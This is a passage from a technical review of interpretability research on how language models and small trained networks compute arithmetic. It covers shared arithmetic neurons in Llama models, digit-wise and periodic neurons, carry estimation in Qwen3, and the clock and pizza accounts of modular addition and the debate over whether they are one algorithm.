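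Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested individual neurons much more fully. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format greatly affected accuracy on multiplication. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, got 21% right as symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as code. Llama 3 8B got 75%, 65% and 97%.

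For each of the three formats, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers kept roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer that were on all three lists and removed the other neurons in the later layers. Removing only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only with those parts in place.

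The researchers also took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while results for division were more mixed. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

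Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit. That is plausible, but the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already computed the answer. If the neurons encode the answer, copying their activations transfers it regardless of how the model computed it. The original fault could also lie earlier, for example in attention heads that failed to move the right numbers from a long word problem to the last position.

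The labels were less stable across the three formats than the neurons were. Naganna and colleagues used the same matching program to compare the groups of labels that each neuron received in each format. In Llama 3 8B, an average of only 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same groups in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for each of the other three operations. These figures are well above chance, which would give about 5% for addition and less for the others. Partial agreement was much higher, with two formats sharing 75% of a neuron's groups of labels on average.

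The program labelled only 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition and 424 of the 768 for division. It seems that the same neurons perform much of the computation in every format, but that the five types of rule describe their roles imperfectly.

### Rules that may belong to a larger structure

Two studies of Llama models each suggest a simpler principle that could produce many of these rules. One principle involves the digits of the answer, and the other involves repeating cycles.

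Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models compute the hundreds, tens and units separately. ("Modular" here means that the mechanism has separate parts, not that the numbers wrap around.) They looked for neurons whose activation depended on the digits in one place, such as the 7 and 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the units have their own neurons, the model should now answer 573.

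In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were about half as high. The swaps changed only the intended digit much more often than they changed more than one digit, so the groups are at least partly separate. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the digit groups for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%.

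Carrying is the main gap in this account. The main experiments used only problems without carries. When the researchers copied in units from a problem with a carry, such as 347 + 415, the model was much more likely to answer 572 than 582. It changed the units but did not carry the 1, so some other mechanism must handle carries. Until that mechanism is known, it is hard to call the digit groups a complete algorithm.

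Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics are parts of these groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even answers among the units neurons and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. These placements make sense because the units digit determines whether a number is even and the hundreds digit determines whether it is in the 900s. The groups cannot explain every rule, because whether a number is a multiple of 13 depends on all its digits. The multiplication neuron in the table above must therefore belong to something else.

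*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a common structure. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first added 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converted 14 into February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months as they had expected. When they copied the relevant part of the internal vector from a question about months into an addition problem, the model never answered with a month, and more than 60% of the time it answered with the ordinary sum or that sum plus 100.

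The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced accuracy only to 86%. Based on the knockouts by rule, we would expect a much smaller effect from so few neurons. The effect is perhaps larger because later layers depend on their output.

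The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group responds in a cycle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, a neuron with a period of 10 responds in the same way to sums of 14 and 24. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a point on a circle that gives the sum's position in the cycle. The group with a period of 2 contains one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Removing these two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity.

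Many of these neurons could also be labeled with rules from the bag of heuristics. A period of 2 corresponds to a rule about even and odd numbers, and a period of 10 to a rule about the last digit. But one short description now covers the whole group: for each of six periods, find where the sum falls in the cycle. A neuron for odd numbers paired with one for even numbers also forms a complete set, which a systematic procedure requires and a random assortment of rules does not.

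Nikankin and colleagues found no neurons that matched a single remainder on division by 20 or 50. Their program might have missed neurons with those periods, because such a neuron can respond to several consecutive remainders.

The order of the steps matters here too. The model in this experiment completes the sum around layer 18 and later converts it into a month, whereas a bag of heuristics has no fixed order. In ordinary addition, many of the late neurons with range or digit rules might similarly convert a sum that the model has already found into a score for each possible answer. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) also reports that neurons in lower layers activate neurons in higher ones and that both raise the probability of the answer. None of the knockouts by Nikankin and colleagues tests whether the order matters.

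One paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), has partly checked the 28 neurons. It used a faster method that estimates each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. For addition, the 40 highest-ranked neurons included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, they included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had found.

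The evidence for this structure so far covers only one model and the addition of numbers up to 100. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with longer periods, because the 28 neurons did worst when both numbers were large. Subtraction, multiplication and division may work differently, and rules such as the one for multiples of 13 do not obviously match any of the six periods. For addition of small numbers, however, it is now reasonable to conclude that some of the rules are related.

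### Models that write one digit at a time

Nikankin and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that represent each number as a single token, because the written methods people use depend on separating the digits. A model that represents each digit as a token also has an easier task at each step, because it only predicts one digit.

Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, works this way. Baeumel and colleagues examined it just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. Neurons for the hundreds digit made up 70% to 90% of each layer, and there were none for the units digit. A group for the tens digit appeared in four layers and then shrank, possibly because the model needs that digit only to check for a carry.

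Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carries in Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. A model that writes from left to right has to include a carry in each digit before it has written the digits to the right. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The quantity carried into the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1.

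The model made most of its mistakes when this quantity was close to a whole number, as we would expect if its estimate were slightly noisy. A true value of 0.98 could easily come out as 1.01, which would make the next digit too high by one. In the vectors of the final layer, wrong answers also tended to lie between the clusters for the right digit and its neighbour.

This account replaces the many separate rules of the bag of heuristics with a single quantity, and it predicts which problems a model will get wrong. But Wen and colleagues worked mainly with whole vectors from the final layer and did not trace the estimate to individual neurons. Many neurons with approximate range rules could together produce such an estimate.

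## The clock and pizza accounts of modular addition

Researchers can run a small modular-addition network on every possible input, and they have developed two geometric accounts of how such networks add. In the clock account, the network represents the two input numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles. In the pizza account, the network takes the midpoint of the two points and computes the answer from the midpoint's direction.

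Nanda and colleagues described the clock procedure in a one-layer network that adds modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives three tokens, for example "60 80 =", for which it must give the highest logit to 27, because 60 + 80 = 140 and 140 − 113 = 27. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so the network has to learn from examples alone that they behave like numbers.

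The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors that the network stores for the 113 numbers. Of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, only six were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

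### Adding angles by multiplying coordinates

At frequency k, the angle between one number and the next is w = 360° × k/n. The network stores the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each number a, and has to find the coordinates of the sum from those of a and b. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

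To score a candidate answer c, the network takes the dot product of this new point with the point for c:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for other candidates.

On an ordinary clock, where n = 12, k = 1 and w = 30°, 10 + 3 = 1. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 1, which is at 30°. Adding the angles gives the same result: 300° + 90° = 390°, or 30° after a full turn. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

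One frequency is rarely enough in practice. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from all its frequencies. The table shows the effect if every frequency has equal weight.

| Frequency | Right answer | Answer off by 8 | Answer off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
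| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Most of a network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, but an attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions, using weights that depend on the input. In this network, the weight on the first number was close to 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. That formula accounted for 98% to 99% of the variation in each head's weights. When the head multiplies such a weight by a vector that also contains waves, it produces the products used in the identities.

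Only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mostly amplified the original waves. The MLP must produce the products for the remaining frequencies. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's activations contain these products, but did not explain how the neurons compute them.

### Evidence for the clock

Under the clock account, the last step of a network with five frequencies should use only ten quantities from the MLP, a cosine and a sine of the sum for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions describe the weights between the neurons and the logits almost perfectly. The predicted cosine or sine accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along each direction. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

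Individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. These neurons form five groups, one for each frequency, and the same formula applies to every group.

Several interventions support this reading, which predicts unusually well which parts of the network's computation can be removed and which are needed. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing every frequency except the five key ones from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity made the network worse than random guessing.

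Before learning this procedure, the network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and still failed on almost all other pairs. Over the next 8,000 epochs the waves gradually strengthened, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. It then jumped as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. For thousands of epochs, the network contained both something like a lookup table and a growing general procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms.

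The products also appear in a very different network, an image generator studied in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). The generator receives pictures representing a and b and must draw the picture for their sum. Its attention layer contains the separate waves for a and b, and its feed-forward block contains the products.

### Reading the answer from a midpoint

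In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the clock procedure and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two one-layer networks on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for addition modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. In Model A, every attention head gives both numbers the same fixed weight, so attention can add their vectors but not multiply them. (Model A is the pizza and Model B the clock, though one sentence in the paper swaps them.) Both models placed the numbers on circles and learned the task, so Model A must have found the sum without using the clock procedure.

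The midpoint of two points on a circle already contains the angle of the sum, in a disguised form:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The coordinates on the right describe a point at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front of them depends only on the difference between a and b. Its size sets how far the midpoint is from the centre, and a negative factor moves the midpoint to the opposite side.

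For 10 + 3 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). It lies about 0.26 from the centre, at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

Doubling also corrects for the negative factor. The pair 5 + 8 also sums to 1 modulo 12, but its midpoint lies at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is again 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to one such line than to any other form a pair of opposite wedges, which are slices of the pizza.

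Doubling an angle exactly would take multiplication, since cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t. Absolute values give a good approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. These networks can easily compute absolute values because their neurons use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), their sum is |x|.

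Suppose the midpoint has coordinates x and y. The network can then compute a new point:

x′ = |x| − |y|

y′ = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

The formula for x′ is the approximation above, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The formula for y′ applies the same approximation after a turn of 45°, which gives the sine instead of the cosine. For 10 + 3, the new point is (0.183, 0.095), at an angle of 27° instead of 30°. The nearest number is still 1, with a score of 0.206, compared with 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2.

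Trained networks use more than these few absolute values. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons used for a single circle. The neurons' combined output closely followed a wave at twice the midpoint's angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as a form of numerical integration. A later section examines that account.

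The two procedures thus lead to different logits for a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor does not change which answer scores highest, unless the factor is zero. But it shrinks all the scores when a and b are far apart on the circle, so small errors elsewhere in the network can change the result.

The pizza procedure fails for 1 + 7 on an ordinary clock. These numbers are at 30° and 210°, opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint, but the three sums are 8, 10 and 0. The clock procedure still works, since 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the most nearly opposite pairs the extra factor is only about 0.03.

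### Tests that separate the two procedures

Zhong and colleagues measured these differences. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity between the effects of small changes to the two numbers' stored vectors, taken over 100 random combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. In a pizza network, only the sum of the vectors matters, so the same small change to either vector has the same effect on a logit. A clock network multiplies a's coordinates by b's, so the effect of changing a's coordinates depends on b's. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

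This result is strong evidence that Model A does not multiply coordinates as the clock algorithm requires. It is much weaker evidence for the pizza algorithm, because a network with constant attention first adds the two vectors, so its gradients would be almost symmetric whatever its MLP did.

The researchers tested for the extra factor in the pizza formula with a measure called distance irrelevance. For each difference a − b, they calculated the standard deviation of the right answer's logit across pairs with that difference. They averaged these standard deviations and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A model that used only the pizza method, with one circle, would score 0, since its right answer's logit depends only on the difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

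In a perfect clock, the right answer would have the same logit for every pair, so there would be no variation to analyse. The score of 0.85 therefore describes Model B's imperfections, and shows that they depend little on a − b. When the researchers looked at one circle at a time, the right answer's logit varied with a + b instead. They had not expected this, and suggested that the final step, which reads the answer from the angle, was imprecise.

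The best evidence for the pizza account comes from the logits. Zhong and colleagues replaced the stored vectors with versions that kept only one circle, then compared all 205,379 of Model A's logits with each formula. For the model's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%.

The relevant evidence is the pizza formula's near-perfect fit. The clock formula's 75% fit does not partially support the clock, because the two formulas share the wave cos(w(a + b − c)), so each fits the other's logits fairly well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the pizza formula and found that the clock formula accounted for 81% of their variance.

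Sager and colleagues instead measured how much the fit improves when the pizza formula is added to the clock formula. The gain was 19 percentage points for artificial pizza logits, but at most 0.12 points for the networks they trained on addition modulo 31. Those networks had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, yet the clock formula accounted for only 57% of the variance in the logits of their standard network. A high distance irrelevance is therefore stronger evidence against the pizza formula than for the claim that a network's logits closely follow the clock formula.

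### How imperfect circles correct each other

With only one circle kept, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, although the paper also gives 99.7% for the three main circles. Model B, also with three circles, answered every pair correctly.

The circles compensate for one another because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. Model A's main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44. In 30 + 4, the numbers differ by 26, which makes them almost opposite at frequency 17, where the extra factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The frequency-17 circle therefore contributes almost nothing here, but the other two still favour 34.

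Model A also had a more specialised backup. Each of its main circles came with what Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza, a circle at twice the frequency. On the ordinary clock, doubling the frequency puts 1 at 60° and 7 at 420°, which is also 60°. Two numbers that were opposite on the original circle now coincide, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. The answer, 8, is at 240° on the original circle, opposite that midpoint. For 2 + 8, the doubled circle gives 120°, and the answer, 10, is at 300° on the original. Raising the score of the answer opposite the midpoint therefore covers the pairs on which the main pizza fails.

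That rule is wrong for other pairs. For 4 + 4, the midpoint on the doubled circle is at 240°, the same direction as the answer, so the rule lowers the score of 8. This does no harm as long as the main pizza, which is at its strongest when the two numbers are equal, has more weight. In general, the accompanying circle adds a multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w still belongs to the main circle. The first factor is 1 for opposite numbers and −1 for equal ones.

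In the fully trained Model A, these extra circles hardly mattered. Accuracy was 16.7% with them alone, and removing them reduced it only from 100% to 99.7%. In another network with constant attention, examined after 600 epochs, removing one such circle reduced accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles form early to compensate for the failures of the main ones, and that weight decay later makes them less important.

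Yip and colleagues retrained 151 networks with constant attention and found a larger role for the doubled frequencies. In about 84% of the neurons, the second-strongest frequency was twice the strongest. In the network they studied most closely, the clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to the doubled frequencies, which compensate where the pizza's logits are weak.

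This result does not contradict the 99% fit in Model A, which came from one circle at a time, but it does mean that a network can have pizza-like parts and clock-like outputs. Yip and colleagues also trained with a weight decay of 0.01, while Zhong and colleagues used 2. This difference may be why the extra frequencies survived in one case and faded in the other.

Error correction also happens among the neurons within a circle. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron specialised in one frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. Within each frequency, the neurons' waves started at evenly spaced points around the circle. A single neuron gives a noisy signal about the sum, but this spacing makes much of the noise cancel out, a process He and colleagues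 compare to a majority vote.

In the networks of Sager and colleagues, accuracy built up gradually as more frequencies were kept, and no small set was enough. There are 15 possible frequencies modulo 31. Keeping only the two strongest in the input weights gave the standard network an accuracy of 23%. Keeping four gave 57%, six gave 86% and eight gave 97%. Yet when the two strongest were removed and the rest kept, the network was still correct on 83% of pairs.

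Each circle therefore works much like a heuristic, but all the circles follow one formula and differ only in frequency.

### Between the pizza and the clock

To see what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between Model A and Model B. They introduced an attention rate α and calculated each head's attention weights as

α × (ordinary attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention)

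The network is like Model A at α = 0 and like Model B at α = 1. Among one-layer networks of a fixed width, low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them.

Wider networks changed from the pizza to the clock at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues explain that extra width makes the linear layers and the MLP more powerful, but each attention weight is still a single number. The pizza needs only addition and absolute values, so a wide network can learn it even when multiplication is available. After several tries, they obtained a pizza in a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention. The network's distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 0.995.

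Some networks fell between the two types. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. The procedure can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared.

The dividing line between clocks and pizzas depends partly on the researchers' choices. They describe a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of pizzas and above 0.4 as typical of clocks, but used a cut-off of 0.6 when they mapped the change from one to the other. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recalculated both measures for many new networks. They calculated gradient symmetricity from every combination of inputs and answers instead of a sample of 100. Networks with constant attention overlapped substantially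 with those with ordinary attention, and neither measure always distinguished them.

The map also leaves out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues included a network only if its stored vectors formed nearly perfect circles. This was true of 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the excluded networks, the vectors lay along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

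The test for circles was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been less unusual than they seem. A network passed only if its stored vectors followed a wave of a single frequency almost exactly along each of the four directions in which they varied most. If two circles were equally strong, their waves could mix in the same direction, and the network would fail even though it used circles. We therefore can't conclude that two-thirds of one-layer networks used an entirely different procedure. But the clock and the pizza are well-supported descriptions of only a minority of the networks in this experiment.

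In 2023, Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design or starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm for the same task. They argued that researchers should map the range of algorithms that networks learn instead of expecting a single familiar one. Their experiments show that networks can differ in how they combine two points on a circle. Both McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now dispute that this makes the clock and the pizza different algorithms, arguing that they are versions of the same one.

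## When two mechanisms count as the same algorithm

The clock and the pizza matter beyond modular addition because of the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. If it holds, findings from one small network should carry over to others. Two different procedures for one simple task looked like a counterexample. McCracken and colleagues, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, an overlapping team, argue that it is not one. Their case comes down to four claims:

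1. The first layer of neurons in clock and pizza networks contains the same kind of neuron, which adds a wave in the first number to a wave in the second.
2. Each such neuron picks out a set of similar candidate answers, and a few frequencies are enough to single out the right one.
3. In both kinds of network, the neurons of one frequency form the same geometric shape.
4. Networks that have all this in common run the same algorithm, whatever their other differences.

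Experiments and proofs can check everything here except the last claim, which is a decision about what the word "algorithm" should cover.

### Neurons that respond to near-remainders

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if it receives one wave from each number:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

As before, w is 360° × k/n for frequency k. The phases φ and φ′ set where the two waves peak. If the total is positive, the neuron changes the score of each candidate answer c by a multiple of cos(wc + φ + φ′). It is most active when a and b are both at the angles where their waves peak, and it then adds most to the scores of candidates at the sum of those angles.

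For example, with n = 12 and frequency 4, the wave cos(wa) repeats every three numbers. It equals 1 at 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −0.5 everywhere else, so its positive part is nonzero only at multiples of 3. A set of numbers that leave the same remainder, as these do when divided by 3, is called a coset. The exact Chinese remainder theorem works by intersecting cosets.

No such test exists for n = 13, because 13 is prime. At frequency 4 the wave now equals 1 at 0, 0.89 at 3 and 10, 0.57 at 6 and 7, and 0.12 at 4 and 9. It is negative at the other six numbers. If you count in threes and wrap around at 13, the seven positive numbers come in a row: 4, 7, 10, 0, 3, 6, 9. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. Its members are close together when you count in the right steps, but they are not equivalent in the way that multiples of 3 are modulo 12.

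They prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, and that later neurons are active on combinations of these cosets. In the resulting scheme, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, the network uses a few frequencies, gives each one a group of neurons with different phases, and adds up the neurons' effects on the scores.

McCracken and colleagues added the word "approximate" after a stricter hypothesis failed. They first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever n had suitable factors. For n = 66, the networks did prefer frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that do not divide it. The neurons for both kinds of frequency looked alike, so the researchers widened the definition to include them all.

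The evidence for simple neurons is good in the first layer. In networks with one to four MLP layers and no attention, McCracken and colleagues replaced every neuron with fitted waves and kept accuracy at 100% across most training settings. In transformers, which have attention, waves in a and b alone were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b, which are the clock's products. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both architectures contain both mechanisms, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

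### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues calculate how many frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from its closest competitors. They suppose that a network draws m frequencies at random and scores each candidate c with the sum of the waves cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

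m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

ρ is the required chance of success, and δ is the required lead as a share of the right answer's score. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65 for n = 59 and 6.53 for n = 590, so 5 and 7 frequencies are enough. Making n ten times larger adds only about two frequencies. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect, because the formula depends on n and ρ only through n/(2 − 2ρ).

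The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but fewer can also work. For n = 113 and the same ρ and δ, it gives 6, but the five networks that Nanda and colleagues examined used between three and five. Training doesn't pick frequencies at random, and it may find sets that work unusually well together. When McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on many values of n, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n in all three.

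This is a prediction about networks in general, but it has two limits. First, it fails for networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate on/off input instead of a trained vector. These networks learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or trained vectors reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

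The calculation is also limited because it assumes clock-like scores, which leave out the pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For 30 + 4 in the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, these factors add up to only 0.90 across the three main frequencies. The right answer would then score 0.90 instead of 3, less than one full frequency provides. So the bound does not show that a pizza network with the same number of frequencies has the same lead on every sum.

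### Discs and tori

To compare geometry, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study all the neurons of one frequency together. Suppose each neuron has equal phases for its two numbers. Its input can then be rewritten as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The right-hand side is twice one coordinate of the midpoint between a and b, measured along a direction set by φ. No matter how many neurons there are, their inputs depend only on the midpoint's two coordinates, and the midpoints of all pairs fill a disc. The pizza account starts from these facts.

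If the phases differ freely, the neurons together preserve all four coordinates, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The pairs (a, b) lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each number. The disc is a projection of this torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that only these two shapes can occur if the neurons are simple, the two phases follow the same probability distribution, and the phases can vary over a continuous range. The second assumption is plausible because a + b = b + a. Together, the assumptions rule out the clock's circle, on which a pair's position depends only on a + b. But this follows almost immediately from the first assumption, since a wave in a plus a wave in b contains no product of the two. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether real networks avoid the clock.

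For this they trained 703 networks of each of four architectures on addition modulo 59. For each neuron they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly. If the phases are equal, this pair has a = b. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

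The discrepancy between constant attention, the supposed pizza, and ordinary attention, the supposed clock, was 0.0237 using the peak of each neuron's activity and 0.0181 using its centre. (An appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210.) Both architectures differed far more, by 0.17 to 0.21, from networks without attention that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side. Those networks form tori.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In a group of neurons from each, two coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs formed a disc. This is the strongest evidence against the original division, because even a published example of a clock has a pizza's geometry in its first layer of neurons.

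Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that the clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice", which holds for the bulk of neurons in the architectures they tested but not for networks in general. An appendix to their paper reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain product terms, with attention acting as a weak multiplier. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads had weights of the form needed to make such products. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* provides a clearer exception, an image generator in which single waves largely disappear from the input to the feed-forward neurons and products dominate.

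The two architectures still differ on the older measures. The discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention was 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which compares the effects of small changes to the two numbers' vectors. Two architectures can evidently have neurons with very similar preferred pairs and still respond differently when a researcher changes one input.

### How noisy neurons reach the right answer

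A disc contains the information needed for the sum, but each neuron reads it badly. He and colleagues work out the error for neurons that square their input, which are easier to analyse than ReLU neurons. With equal phases φ, one neuron's effect on candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the clock's score, which is highest for the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. If neurons with different phases add their effects, these errors can cancel while the first term accumulates. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough, because each error then consists of three waves spaced 120° apart, which sum to zero.

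A proof by He and colleagues shows how the majority vote works. If every frequency has the same number of neurons, with equal strengths and balanced phases, the votes add up to a sharp peak at the right answer and two smaller peaks at 2a and 2b, where a and b are the numbers being added. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the answer 14 scores 10.5 in suitable units, 10 and 18 score 4.75, and all the others score −1.

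The smaller peaks come from the factor in front of the brackets, which is a squared version of the pizza's factor. All neurons of one frequency share this factor when their phases are equal, so combining their outputs cannot remove it. On an ordinary clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, so every neuron with equal phases receives zero input from 1 + 7.

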